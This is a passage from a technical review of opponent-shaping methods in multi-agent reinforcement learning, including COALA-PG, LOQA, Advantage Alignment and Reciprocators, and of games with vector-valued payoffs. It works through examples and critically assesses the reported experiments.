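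When Khan and colleagues trained M-FOS with PPO instead of evolution, it earned only 7.42 in this game. They concluded that only evolutionary training works over such long horizons.

### When the opponent learns from a batch

One reason policy gradients work poorly is that opponents usually learn from batches. An opponent may play B episodes in parallel and average over them before updating, so one action in one episode has only about 1/B of the influence on that update.

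Suppose an action costs agent 1 a point now and, through the opponent's update, raises agent 1's return by 3/B in each of the next B parallel episodes. The total gain is 3 whatever B is, so the action is worth taking. With B = 16, a learner that credits the action only with later rewards in the same copy of the game gives it a weight of

−1 + 3/16 = −0.81,

and learns to avoid it. The correct weight includes the gains in all 16 copies. Agent 1 wants to maximise its average return per copy, so the weight is

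(−1 + 3)/16 = +0.125.

The incorrect weight is negative whenever B is above 3. A shaper trained this way can therefore learn to defect even when shaping would earn it more reward.

Meulemans and colleagues derive the correct weights in a method called COALA-PG, short for co-agent learning-aware policy gradients. They treat all B copies of the game as one environment. Its hidden state contains the situation in every copy and the opponent's current parameters. Over M episodes of T rounds, agent 1 maximises

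J = E[ (1/B) Σ_b Σₗ rₗᵇ ],

where rₗᵇ is its reward in copy b, and l counts rounds from 1 to MT without restarting between episodes. The same policy network acts separately in each copy, using the copy's whole history h. It can therefore also play a single game against another learning-aware agent.

Let Cₗᵇ be the rewards in copy b from round l to the end of the current episode, and let Fₗᵇ be the rewards in copy b from all later episodes. The theorem states that

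∇J = E[ Σ_b Σₗ ∇log π(uₗᵇ | hₗᵇ) · (Cₗᵇ + Σ_b′ Fₗᵇ′)/B ].

The proof starts from the general policy-gradient formula, which weights each action by everything agent 1 earns afterwards in all copies. Until the opponent updates, an action in one copy can't affect the others, so the other copies' rewards in the current episode contribute zero on average, and Meulemans and colleagues drop them.

The result differs from an ordinary policy gradient on separate copies in three ways:

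- It credits each action with later episodes' rewards in all copies, because the opponent's update affects all of them.
- It adds the terms for different copies instead of averaging them. Each action's influence on the opponent is already of order 1/B, so averaging would make the shaping signal vanish in large batches.
- It divides the current episode's return by B, which puts present and future rewards on the same scale.

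M-FOS, as Meulemans and colleagues reconstruct it from its published code, gets two of these right but leaves the current episode's return undivided. In the example, that is enough to reverse the sign:

| Rule | Weight on each action | Terms for the B copies | Weight in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| COALA-PG | (C + ΣF)/B | Added | +0.125 |
| M-FOS | C + ΣF/B | Added | −0.81 |
| Separate copies | C + F | Averaged | −0.81 |

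M-FOS's earlier scores in matrix games still stand, because Lu and colleagues calculated those returns exactly.

COALA-PG needs no second derivatives. It measures how agent 1's behaviour changes the data that the opponent learns from, while LOLA differentiates through a model of the opponent's update. LOLA can get more detailed information from each update if its model is accurate, but Meulemans and colleagues warn that this detail can do harm if the model is inaccurate.

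### What COALA-PG agents learned

In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, mutual cooperation earned 1 per round and mutual defection 0. Each lifetime had 20 episodes of 10 rounds, and naive learners updated from batches of 16. All methods used the same type of recurrent network, so differences in their results should come mainly from the training rule.

Against naive learners alone, COALA-PG agents earned considerably more than the alternatives. They encouraged cooperation early in the learner's lifetime and exploited the learner towards the end. M-FOS agents defected from the start. So did agents trained on separate copies, as we would expect from the equal weights in the example.

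Meulemans and colleagues then trained groups of four shapers. Each shaper met a naive learner three times out of four and another shaper otherwise, without being told which. COALA-PG agents learned to extort the naive learners and cooperate with each other, whereas groups trained with M-FOS or separate copies ended up defecting. When one COALA-PG agent and one M-FOS agent trained against naive learners and each other, they earned 0.850 and 0.853 per round in their shared games, close to the reward for full cooperation.

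The second test was CleanUp-lite, a small version of a game from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent tests. Two agents move around a grid with a river on one side and an orchard on the other. Picking an apple earns 1 point. Each step, a new apple grows with probability

1 − min(1, D/3),

where D is the number of dirty river squares. The game starts with three dirty squares, so no apples grow until somebody cleans. Cleaning earns nothing directly and helps both agents, so each would rather leave it to the other. An agent can also zap the other, which usually freezes it for five steps.

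Against naive learners, COALA-PG agents earned more than agents trained by the other model-free methods, and got the learners to do more of the cleaning and less of the zapping. The learners were exploited, but they still earned more than they did against the other methods' agents, because a cleaner river produced more apples. In mixed groups, COALA-PG agents shared the cleaning more evenly with each other and zapped less.

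The comparisons used five runs per method, and Meulemans and colleagues report most results as curves. The advantage over M-FOS is still convincing, because it appears in both games and the theory predicts it. The gradient in the theorem is unbiased, but most of the experiments used PPO, which limits updates and so doesn't follow that gradient exactly.

### The cost of simulated lifetimes

A single data point in the meta-game is an opponent's whole learning process. Multiplying out the published training settings gives roughly these numbers:

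| Experiment | Simulated opponents | Learning steps per opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Good Shepherd, differentiable, matrix games | 10,000 | 50 |
| Good Shepherd, evolution, matrix games | 2.6 million | 50 |
| Shaper, Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix | 1 million | 500 |
| COALA-PG, Prisoner's Dilemma | 384,000 | 20 |
| COALA-PG, CleanUp-lite | 1.5 million | 100 |

Khan and colleagues needed about five days on eight graphics processors to train each method on the grid version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They used an 8-by-8 grid because they didn't have enough compute for a larger one.

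The amount of data needed can grow very quickly with the size of the game because each state of the meta-game contains whole policies. A policy that remembers one round has five probabilities. If we round each probability to one of ten values, there are 10⁵ possible policies and 10¹⁰ possible pairs. A policy that remembers two rounds has 21 probabilities, which gives 10²¹ possible policies. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) proves a bound for M-FOS that grows exponentially with the number of states and actions in the underlying game, and its experiments in matching pennies show the same growth. Neural networks can do better when similar policies call for similar responses, but they aren't guaranteed to.

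Training also requires fresh opponents that the researcher can restart at will. In the mixed CleanUp-lite groups, naive learners would have taken too long to learn from scratch, so Meulemans and colleagues started them as copies of the shapers. An agent that meets its real opponent only once has to train against simulated ones, which may not learn in a similar way.

Some differences between training and testing do little harm. In the grid version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Shaper still earned 21.94 per episode when Khan and colleagues doubled the learner's lifetime to 1,000 episodes. Changing the kind of opponent had a much larger effect. After training only against naive learners, Shaper earned 7.32 against M-FOS, which earned 5.08. Two Good Shepherd agents, which had each earned about 16 against naive learners, earned nothing against each other.

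Researchers can widen the range of training opponents, as Meulemans and colleagues did with their mixed groups, or train a separate shaper for each opponent, as in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025). All the shapers in this section also trained separately for each game, and none of the experiments tested whether a shaper could apply what it had learned to a new game.

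## Adding the opponent's values to the signal

A third group of opponent-shaping methods trains with ordinary policy gradients, but the weight on each action depends on the opponent's expected returns as well as the agent's own. These methods don't differentiate through a simulated update, as LOLA does, or learn from many simulated lifetimes, as meta-game methods do.

### Shaping through estimated values

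Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, start from an assumption about how the opponent chooses its actions. Let Q²(s, b) be the return the opponent can expect if it takes action b in situation s and both players then follow their current policies. LOQA assumes that the opponent's policy is

π²(b|s) = exp Q²(s, b) / Σ_b′ exp Q²(s, b′).

Since agent 1's later behaviour affects these values, it also affects the opponent's policy. In the earlier game, cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. If agent 1's reciprocity is r and we ignore effects beyond the next round, cooperating changes the opponent's return by 2r − 1. The formula predicts that the opponent cooperates 45% of the time when r = 0.4 and 55% when r = 0.6. A LOQA agent gets credit for that difference immediately.

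The prediction depends on the units of reward. If every payoff were ten times larger, the two figures would be 12% and 88%.

An advantage is how much better an action is than the policy's average in the same situation. In these methods, both players' moves in a round determine each player's advantage. A LOQA agent trains as follows:

1. Play episodes and record both players' rewards.
2. Train one critic to estimate its own values and another to estimate the opponent's.
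3. Calculate its own advantage A¹ₜ for each round.
4. Change its policy to increase Σₜ A¹ₜ [log π¹(aₜ|sₜ) + log π̂²(bₜ|sₜ)], where aₜ and bₜ are the two players' moves.

The first logarithm gives the usual policy gradient. In the second, π̂² is the modelled probability of the move the opponent made. To calculate it, agent 1 values that move using the rewards the opponent went on to receive, and values the alternatives using the critic's estimates. DiCE lets the software differentiate those rewards with respect to agent 1's policy. So agent 1 learns to treat the opponent better after that move if the round went well for agent 1, and worse if it went badly.

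In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, LOQA agents learned something close to tit-for-tat in about 15 minutes on one graphics processor. In the Coin Game on a three-by-three grid, two LOQA agents earned about 0.3 per step each, compared with 0.35 for two unconditional cooperators. Against an opponent that always defected, a LOQA agent earned −0.05, about the same as POLA's −0.03.

LOQA's advantage was clearer on larger grids, where retaliating takes more steps. Aghajohari and colleagues set thresholds for how well an agent cooperates with a copy of itself and resists a defector. All three LOQA runs passed the strictest thresholds on grids up to six by six, and two passed at seven by seven. No POLA or M-FOS run passed them on any grid larger than three by three. However, the researchers set the strictest thresholds with LOQA's high scores in mind, and they ran POLA and M-FOS at every grid size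 with the settings from each method's published code.

The LOQA agents trained only against current and past versions of themselves, so these results show that LOQA agents can learn to cooperate with each other, but are little evidence of whether they can shape a different kind of learner.

### Multiplying two advantages

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, simplify LOQA until only a change to the advantage remains. They drop the denominator of the opponent's policy, which turns log π̂² into βQ², where β is how strongly the opponent responds to differences in value. The gradient of Q² is itself a policy gradient, weighted by the opponent's advantages. After rearranging the sums, agent 1 can use ordinary policy-gradient training with

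A\*ₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ (Σ_{k<t} γ^{t−k} A¹ₖ) A²ₜ

in place of A¹ₜ. The sum in brackets measures how much better than expected the game has gone for agent 1 so far. A²ₜ measures how good the current moves are for the opponent.

Suppose βγ = 1. Cooperating has an advantage of −0.4 for agent 1 and 0.5 for the opponent, and defecting has an advantage of 0.4 for agent 1 and −0.5 for the opponent. The table shows the modified advantage after a good history, where the sum is 2, and after a bad one, where it is −2.

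| Past sum | Agent 1's action | A¹ | Extra term | A\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cooperate | −0.4 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | Defect | 0.4 | 2 × (−0.5) = −1 | −0.6 |
| −2 | Cooperate | −0.4 | −2 × 0.5 = −1 | −1.4 |
| −2 | Defect | 0.4 | −2 × (−0.5) = 1 | 1.4 |

A naive learner would move towards defection in all four cases. The extra term makes agent 1 more likely to help the opponent and less likely to harm it when things have gone well, and the reverse when things have gone badly. This is roughly tit-for-tat, and agents in a 16-round Prisoner's Dilemma learned a policy much like it.

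The version submitted for peer review, *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2025), reports Coin Game results with some of these cases switched off. Two complete agents earned 0.28 each. This fell to 0.03 without the case that discourages harm after a good history, 0.10 without the case that encourages harm after a bad history, and 0.12 without the case that discourages help. So agents need both restraint and retaliation to cooperate well, and restraint seems to matter more.

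The bracketed sum covers only earlier rounds, so the method depends on policies that respond to them. If each player's policy in Game X is a single probability, the row player's past advantages average zero and are independent of the current moves, so the extra term also averages zero. The row player then learns to play Top, as a naive learner would. LOLA could move the row player to Bottom if the assumed learning rate were high enough.

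The sum also doesn't record who caused the agent's gains or losses. With several opponents, the formula multiplies the same sum by each opponent's advantage. An agent that loses out because of one opponent will therefore learn to retaliate against all of them.

### Do LOLA and LOQA already do this?

Duque and colleagues claim that LOLA and LOQA implicitly perform Advantage Alignment. The claim is largely accurate for LOQA, whose shaping term has the same form except that each past advantage A¹ₖ is multiplied by 1 − π̂²(bₖ|sₖ). If the opponent was 90% likely to make a move, LOQA multiplies the corresponding advantage by 0.1. This factor comes from the denominator that Advantage Alignment drops.

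The connection to LOLA is plausible, but the proof is weak. LOLA's shaping term is η(∇₁∇₂V²)∇₂V¹. The first factor depends on the opponent's advantages and the second on agent 1's, so we should expect some product of advantages. But the proof in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* instead expands the prediction term, (∇₁∇₂V¹)∇₂V², which Foerster and colleagues left out of LOLA.

The proof also assumes that the gradients of the log-probabilities of all the opponent's actions are orthonormal, meaning they have length one and are at right angles to each other. They can't be, because the probabilities in each situation add up to 1. With two actions, for example, making one more likely makes the other less likely, so the two gradients point in opposite directions.

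A further theorem shows that Advantage Alignment preserves Nash equilibria. At an equilibrium, every action that a player uses has zero advantage for that player, so the extra term is zero. This avoids the problem that LOLA had in the tandem game. But it also means that if both agents always defect, the method gives them no reason to change.

### Negotiating and sharing a harvest

The Negotiation Game tests Advantage Alignment with continuous actions. In each round, two agents bid between 0 and 5 for several items. An agent that values an item at v and bids p receives

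p·v / max(5, p + p′),

where p′ is the other agent's bid. Each item is worth 5 to one agent and 1 to the other. With two such items in opposite orders, agents that bid 5 for everything receive 2.5 + 0.5 = 3 each. If each leaves the other's favourite item alone, both receive 5. Duque and colleagues made all valuations public so that Advantage Alignment wouldn't have better information than the methods they compared it with.

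In the scaled returns of the review version, two PPO agents earned 0.30 each, two Advantage Alignment agents 0.35, and two unconditional cooperators 0.50. Advantage Alignment therefore achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain over PPO, which is weak support for the claim that it solved the dilemma. PPO agents trained on the sum of both agents' rewards earned 0.36 with each other.

Those agents were slightly easier to exploit than Advantage Alignment agents. Against an ordinary PPO agent, they earned 0.27 and their opponent earned 0.40, while an Advantage Alignment agent earned 0.29 and its opponent earned 0.34. Training was also unstable, so the researchers evaluated each run at its best point instead of its last.

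Commons Harvest, another game from Melting Pot, has seven agents picking apples from six bushes. Apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, and don't grow back at all when there are none. In the tests, five copies of the trained agent shared the bushes with two greedy agents. Scores were scaled so that a random agent gets 0 and a reference agent trained for a billion steps gets 1. The best Advantage Alignment agent scored 1.63, and no other method scored above PPO's 0.94.

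The researchers chose the best of ten training runs, so this result shows what the method can achieve, not what it typically achieves. The successful agents were also less friendly than tit-for-tat. With β = 1, they guarded individual bushes, drove others away by zapping them, and picked the apples with some restraint. With β = 0.5, agents in most runs learned to grab apples as fast as possible. With β = 2, agents moved between bushes and ate only some of the apples on each. That policy produced the highest joint return of the three, but greedy agents could exploit it.

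### Companies, investors and the climate

Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, apply the method to InvestESG, a simulated economy. Over 100 years, five companies decide how much capital to spend on reducing climate risk, and three investors decide which companies to fund. The probability of each kind of harmful event in year t is

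Pₜ = μt / (1 + λUₜ) + P₀,

where P₀ is its initial probability, Uₜ is everything the companies have spent on mitigation so far, and μ and λ are constants. Mitigation by one company protects all of them.

The original settings did not create a dilemma. PPO investors reached much the same outcome even when their environmental incentives were so strong that they effectively ignored their own profits. For a simplified version of the simulator, the researchers prove that whether there is a dilemma depends on λ, the effectiveness of mitigation. If λ is too low, mitigation isn't worthwhile for anyone, and if it is high enough, a selfish company will pay for it alone. Between these levels, mitigation benefits the group but not the company that pays. To create a dilemma in the full simulator, they multiplied λ by 70.

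Advantage Alignment agents then ended with more total wealth than PPO agents, including PPO agents with environmental incentives. They reached the same final climate risk while spending less on mitigation and dividing investment more evenly between companies. PPO agents trained on summed rewards did comparably well only when there were no more than two companies and two investors, while Advantage Alignment still worked with ten of each.

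Even PPO agents without environmental incentives spent too much on mitigation, which doesn't fit the usual account of shapers persuading free riders to contribute. The Advantage Alignment agents seem to have gained by spending at better times and coordinating who paid.

The compared methods also differed in parameter sharing, not just in the advantage formula. All the companies in the Advantage Alignment runs shared one set of parameters, as did all the investors, while the PPO agents had separate ones. The researchers chose the better arrangement for each method, but sharing parameters could itself make coordination easier. Because of this and the rescaled simulator, the results are better evidence about the learning method than about climate policy.

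### Keeping a balance of favours

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, try to separate what the opponent did from everything else that affected the agent's return. Their agents are called Reciprocators. The influence of player i on player j is

VI(i→j) = Qⱼ(s, a) − Qⱼ(s, a with i's action averaged out).

The second value is what j could have expected if i had followed its usual policy and everyone else had acted as they did. A Reciprocator (R) keeps a running balance with its opponent (O):

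Bₜ = Bₜ₋₁ + VI(O→R) − VI(R→O).

In each round, it receives a reward of Bₜ₋₁ · VI(R→O) on top of its ordinary reward, and it then learns by standard policy gradients.

Suppose the balance starts at 0 and rises to 2 when the opponent does something worth 2 to the Reciprocator. If the Reciprocator returns a favour worth 1, it earns an extra reward of 2 and the balance falls to 1. A second favour of the same size earns an extra 1 and brings the balance back to 0, so further favours earn nothing extra. If the opponent had instead caused a loss of 2, the Reciprocator would earn the extra rewards by harming the opponent. In Advantage Alignment, by contrast, returning a favour doesn't reduce the weight of past rounds, which fades only through discounting.

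The extra reward arrives in the same episode as the favour, so the agent gets immediate credit for influencing the opponent. The signal is still a single number, but the agent needs much more information to calculate it.

Zhou and colleagues tested Reciprocators in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation earns −1 per round and mutual defection −2. The table shows results against a naive learner.

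| Agent | Agent earns | Naive learner earns |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | −1.03 | −1.06 |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS | −0.65 | −1.88 |
| Another naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |

M-FOS earned the most, but only the Reciprocator brought the naive learner close to full cooperation. When the two played each other, the Reciprocator earned −1.06 and M-FOS earned −0.98, so M-FOS could exploit the Reciprocator only slightly.

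In the Coin Game, Reciprocators were better than M-FOS at getting naive learners to favour their own coins, and needed only a fraction of the training episodes. Two Reciprocators together averaged about 8 points per 32 steps, compared with about 2 for Foerster and colleagues' LOLA agents when they had to model their opponents.

When the researchers estimated returns from sampled play, cooperation rose and fell in cycles. As the naive learner settled into cooperating, its actions stopped differing from its usual policy. Its measured influence therefore fell towards zero, and its cooperation, however valuable, no longer counted as a favour. The Reciprocator, now driven mainly by its ordinary reward, began to exploit the learner. The learner responded by defecting, which made its influence large again, and the Reciprocator went back to reciprocating.

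### Paying the other player

Agents can also reward each other directly, as in *Learning to Incentivize Others* (2020). Zhou and colleagues describe this approach as differentiating across pairs of episodes. An agent can therefore assess a reward it gives by what happens in the next episode, after the recipient has learned from it.

Payments can turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into a different game. Using the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose each player pays the other 2.5 for cooperating:

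| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Defect | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, so even naive learners will learn to cooperate, without needing to reciprocate or remember earlier rounds. But each player would still prefer to receive payments without making any, so both need a reason to keep paying.

A payment channel can also support an unequal deal. If one player always defects but pays the other 1.1 for cooperating, the other earns 1.1 by cooperating instead of 1 by defecting, and the paying player keeps 3.9.

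In DRIVE (2026), agents exchange reward differences. Under one simple rule of this kind, the agent with the higher reward would give the other agent half the gap between their rewards, which produces the same table as above. Such transfers adjust automatically when rewards change. If every payoff were ten times larger, a fixed transfer of 2.5 would be far too small to offset the extra 20 from defecting against a cooperator, while the half-gap transfer would rise to 25.

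This rule only works if agents report their rewards honestly. Suppose a defector earns 5 while its partner earns 0, but reports only 3. It pays 1.5 instead of 2.5 and keeps 3.5, so defecting again beats the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

Zhou and colleagues object that payment methods need extra actions that many environments don't provide. LOQA, Advantage Alignment and Reciprocators influence the opponent's returns through the game's existing actions.

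### When the estimated values are wrong

LOQA, Advantage Alignment and Reciprocators all depend on how good an action is for the opponent, and the agents in the published experiments had unusually good information about this. LOQA's basic version uses the opponent's real action values, although the agent can substitute its own estimates. Advantage Alignment trains its critic on the opponent's actual rewards, and Reciprocators observe everyone's rewards. The experiments therefore don't show how well the methods would work if agents had to infer the opponent's payoffs from its behaviour.

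An error in sign would be serious. In the earlier example, cooperating after a good history had a modified advantage of 0.6. If the agent wrongly believes that cooperation harms the opponent by 0.5, the modified advantage becomes −0.4 − 1 = −1.4, and the agent learns to stop cooperating when the opponent has treated it well. Mistaking Game X for Game Y would be this kind of error.

Errors in the scale of the opponent's estimated advantages can matter too, because doubling these estimates in Advantage Alignment has the same effect as doubling β. In Commons Harvest, raising β from 1 to 2 turned agents that guarded their bushes into agents that greedy opponents could exploit.

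Errors in the agent's estimates of its own returns can even produce cooperation. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues note that the past sum in the formula should average zero if the critic is accurate. But while an agent is improving, its critic lags behind and underestimates its returns, so its advantages are positive on average. If the average past sum is 1, cooperating in our example has an average modified advantage of −0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1, which pushes the agent towards cooperation whatever the opponent has done. With βγ = 1, this part of the update is the same as training on the sum of both players' rewards.

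The researchers argue that this early bias helps agents avoid settling into mutual defection, and that it fades as the critic catches up. If so, some of the method's success comes from an estimation error rather than reciprocity. If an agent's returns were falling, the same lag would make its critic overestimate them, so the average past sum would be negative and the agent would be drawn towards harming its opponent. This dependence on training details is one reason for caution, particularly since some later attempts to reproduce LOQA and Advantage Alignment have failed.

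An opponent could also manipulate the estimates. Reciprocators compare an action with what the opponent usually does. If they updated that baseline after every episode, an opponent could defect until defection became the baseline and then get credit for cooperating occasionally. Zhou and colleagues therefore train the baseline on a mixture of old and recent episodes and update it only periodically. This slows the manipulation, but it also makes the Reciprocator slower to detect real changes in the opponent's behavior.

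## When payoffs have several components

The methods described so far assume that each player's payoff is a single number. But a commuter may care about both speed and comfort, and the parties to a software contract may care about price, delivery time and features. Scalarisation turns a payoff with several components into one number, for example by taking a weighted sum.

Suppose an agent has two actions, with payoffs (4, 0) and (0, 4), and its utility is the product of the two components. Each action alone has a utility of 0. If the agent takes the first action with probability p, its expected payoff is (4p, 4(1 − p)), and the utility of that payoff is 16p(1 − p). The best policy is an even mixture, which has an expected payoff of (2, 2) and a utility of 4.

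No pair of rewards for the two actions can express this goal. If the actions earn r₁ and r₂, the expected reward is pr₁ + (1 − p)r₂, which is linear in p, so either one action alone is best or, if r₁ = r₂, all policies tie. In Games X and Y, a single number was only a poor learning signal, and summing rewards over a longer period fixed that. Summing the same rewards for longer doesn't help here, because they can't express the goal.

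### Utility of the average, or average utility

The example applies utility to the expected payoff. If the agent instead works out the utility of each play and then averages, every policy scores 0, because each play pays either (4, 0) or (0, 4). With **x** for the payoff vector, the two criteria are:

- utility of the expected payoff, u(E[**x**]), which the literature calls scalarised expected returns
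- expected utility, E[u(**x**)], which it calls expected scalarised returns.

They agree when u is a weighted sum but can differ when it isn't.

Expected utility is the right criterion when each play matters by itself, and the utility of the expected payoff is right when a player cares about the average of many plays. Ropke, Roijers and colleagues (2021), in *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs*, illustrate this with a shared gym. A resident who rarely exercises cares about each workout, while an athlete cares about the balance of a training schedule. When the resident is on the treadmill, the athlete gets (4, 1) in cardio and strength from running and (1, 4) from lifting weights. If the athlete's utility is the product of the two components, either workout alone is worth 4, but an even mixture averages (2.5, 2.5), which is worth 6.25.

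An expected payoff is the average over an endless run of plays. Suppose the agent with payoffs (4, 0) and (0, 4) plays N rounds, choosing each action with probability 1/2, and then multiplies its average payoffs in the two components. The expected product is 4(1 − 1/N), which is 2 for two rounds and 3.96 for 100. The agent could receive this product as a single scalar reward at the end, but that reward would depend on all N rounds instead of just the latest action.

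### A game without an equilibrium

Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020), in *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games*, show that the choice of criterion can radically change a game's equilibria. In the following game, both players receive the same payoff vector:

| | Column plays L | Column plays M |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays L | (4, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Row plays M | (2, 2) | (0, 4) |

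For a payoff (x, y), the row player's utility is x² + y², which favours unbalanced payoffs, and the column player's is xy, which favours balanced ones. Let s be the sum of the two players' probabilities of playing L. The expected payoff is then (2s, 4 − 2s), so the row player's utility is 8 + 8(s − 1)² and the column player's is 4 − 4(s − 1)².

The column player wants s to be exactly 1 and can always choose a probability that achieves this. The row player then has its lowest possible utility and can gain by moving to L or M alone. One of the two always wants to change, so there is no Nash equilibrium. If both players maximised expected utility instead, the game would resemble matching pennies. The row player would get 16 and the column player 0 when their choices match, and they would get 8 and 4 when the choices differ. Both players mixing evenly would be an equilibrium.

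Every finite game with scalar payoffs has an equilibrium, so no table of single numbers can reproduce this game, which has none. Ropke and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists when every player's utility is continuous and quasiconcave. Under a quasiconcave utility, a mixture of two payoffs is never worse than the worse of the two. The row player's utility is not quasiconcave, because (4, 0) and (0, 4) are worth 16 each and their even mixture, (2, 2), is worth 8.

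### Shaping an opponent whose utility is private

*Opponent Learning Awareness and Modelling in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games* (Rădulescu, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2020) extended opponent shaping to games of this kind. The study used the utility of the expected payoff and kept the same two utility functions throughout. Players know the payoff vectors but not each other's utility functions, so an agent can see all of its opponent's payoffs and still not know what the opponent will learn.

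The simplest learner, AC (actor-critic), estimates the payoff vector Q(a) for each action and follows the gradient of u(Σ π(a)Q(a)). In the product example, an agent with p = 0.3 expects (1.2, 2.8), so the product rises at a rate of 2.8 with the first component and 1.2 with the second. The first action therefore has a value of 4 × 2.8 = 11.2 in the gradient and the second has a value of 4 × 1.2 = 4.8, and p rises until the two values are equal at p = 0.5. One number per action is enough for each update if the agent recalculates the numbers whenever its policy changes.

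The first three learners in the table are actor-critic methods, and the last two are policy-gradient methods based on DiCE.

| Learner | How it treats the opponent | What it must know about the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| AC | As part of the environment | Nothing |
| ACOM | Estimates its current policy | Its actions |
| ACOLAM | Also predicts its learning steps | Its actions |
| MO-LOLA | Calculates its learning steps | Its policy parameters and utility function |
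| LOLAM | Estimates its policy and predicts its learning steps | Its actions |

ACOLAM and LOLAM predict the opponent's learning steps with a Gaussian process, a regression method that interpolates between past observations. The agent estimates the opponent's policy from 100 interactions, measures how much the estimate has changed since the last one, and divides by an assumed learning rate. It fits the Gaussian process to the latest 50 changes, using both players' policies as inputs. The agent can then predict how its own policy will affect the opponent's next step without knowing what the opponent is optimizing. However, both policies must stay fixed during each set of 100 interactions, and the agent must assume the form of the opponent's policy.

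The researchers tested the learners on five games. Outcomes in the table give the row player's action first.

| Game | Actions per player | Reported equilibria, with row and column utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (L, M): 10, 3 |
| 2 | 2 | (L, L): 17, 4; (M, M): 13, 6 |
| 3 | 3 | (L, L): 17, 4; (M, M): 13, 6; (R, R): 10, 3 |
| 4 | 2 | None (the game shown earlier) |
| 5 | 3 | None |

Some of these are only approximate equilibria under the paper's criterion. In Games 2 and 3, when the row player chooses L, the column player gets (4, 1) from L and (1, 2) from M. Always choosing L gives the column player a utility of 4, but choosing M one time in six gives it an expected payoff of about (3.5, 1.17) and a utility of 4.08. The column player can also gain slightly by mixing at (R, R).

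Each pairing ran 30 times for 3,000 episodes. Two MO-LOLA agents reached the equilibrium in Game 1 at least about 98% of the time, and reached (L, L) or (M, M) in Games 2 and 3 about 99% of the time. LOLAM agents did much the same without knowing each other's utility functions. But pairs of AC and ACOM agents also generally reached equilibria and avoided the inferior (R, R), so agents didn't need shaping to find a stable outcome.

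Opponent modelling had more effect on who benefited. When an ACOM agent played an AC agent in Games 2 and 3, play shifted towards the ACOM agent's preferred equilibrium. Using ACOLAM instead of ACOM against AC gave the same results, so most of the gain seems to come from knowing the opponent's current policy. The main sign that predicting the opponent's learning adds a further benefit was in Game 3, where a row player using ACOLAM against ACOM got its preferred outcome more often than one using ACOM against ACOLAM. Longer lookahead gave LOLAM agents no advantage.

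ACOLAM also shifted outcomes in its favour against LOLAM in these two games, but this may have little to do with shaping. ACOLAM converged faster, and in Game 2 the LOLAM agent switched actions to match it.

In Games 4 and 5, which have no equilibrium, AC, ACOM and ACOLAM agents ended up at outcomes with payoff (2, 2), the best result for the column player and the worst for the row player. Pairs of MO-LOLA or LOLAM agents instead chose each action about half the time in Game 4. In Game 5, the row player divided its play between L and R while the column player chose M. Rădulescu and colleagues describe this as a middle ground and compare it to a correlated equilibrium, where players coordinate through a shared signal and gain nothing by ignoring it.

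The compromise is doubtful by the paper's own criterion because the long-run average payoff is still (2, 2), which leaves the row player's utility at 8 and the column player's at 4. In Game 4, the row player could get 10 by always choosing L while the column player mixed evenly. The outcome looks more like a compromise if we calculate utility for each play instead of from the average payoff. In Game 5, the row player then gets 10 instead of 8, and the column player gets 3 instead of 4.

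None of the policies in these experiments could respond to earlier moves, so the results say little about shaping through reciprocity.

### Choosing which weighting to learn from

Even an agent whose goal is a fixed weighted sum of payoff components may benefit from learning with different weights. *Online Scalarization in Vector-Valued Games* (Asadollahi, Hawkins and Hale, 2026) tests this in a coordination game with four-component payoffs. The agent aims to maximise the sum of the first two components, and the opponent aims to maximise the sum of the last two. The numbers after each vector are the agent's and the opponent's payoffs, without a common scale factor.

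| | Opponent plays B | Opponent plays S |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays B | (1, 1, 1, 0): 2, 1 | (−1, 1, 1, −1): 0, 0 |
| Agent plays S | (1, −1, −1, 1): 0, 0 | (0, 1, 1, 1): 1, 2 |

Both players want to make the same choice, but the agent prefers B and the opponent prefers S. The agent can learn from one of three weightings of the two payoffs: its own alone, their sum, or its own minus the opponent's. The last weighting gives the agent 1 when both choose B, −1 when both choose S, and 0 otherwise, so B is better for it whatever the opponent does. If the agent settles on B, an opponent learning from its own payoffs will do best by choosing B too.

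The algorithm works in blocks of 500 rounds:

1. An outer learner picks a weighting at random, using its current probabilities.
2. An inner no-regret learner chooses actions and updates its policy with rewards calculated from that weighting. It keeps a separate policy for each weighting.
3. At the end of the block, the outer learner calculates the average payoff under the agent's true goal and uses it to update the probabilities of the weightings.

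The test consisted of 1,000 runs of 10,000 rounds each. When both players used a standard no-regret method with their own goals, 53% of runs ended with both choosing B and 47% with both choosing S. When the agent used the two-level method, 82% ended at B, 9% at S and 9% at neither. If we give each run the payoff of its final equilibrium, the agent's average rises from about 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, while the opponent's falls from about 1.5 to at most 1.2. The payoffs total 3 at either equilibrium, so the agent gained by reaching its preferred one more often, without increasing the joint payoff.

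This is a small test with one game and one kind of opponent. It also lacks an important comparison with an agent that always plays B. Such an agent should lead most no-regret opponents to play B as well. The researchers built the two alternative weightings from the sum and difference of the players' true goals, so an agent that didn't know its opponent's goal could not have built them.

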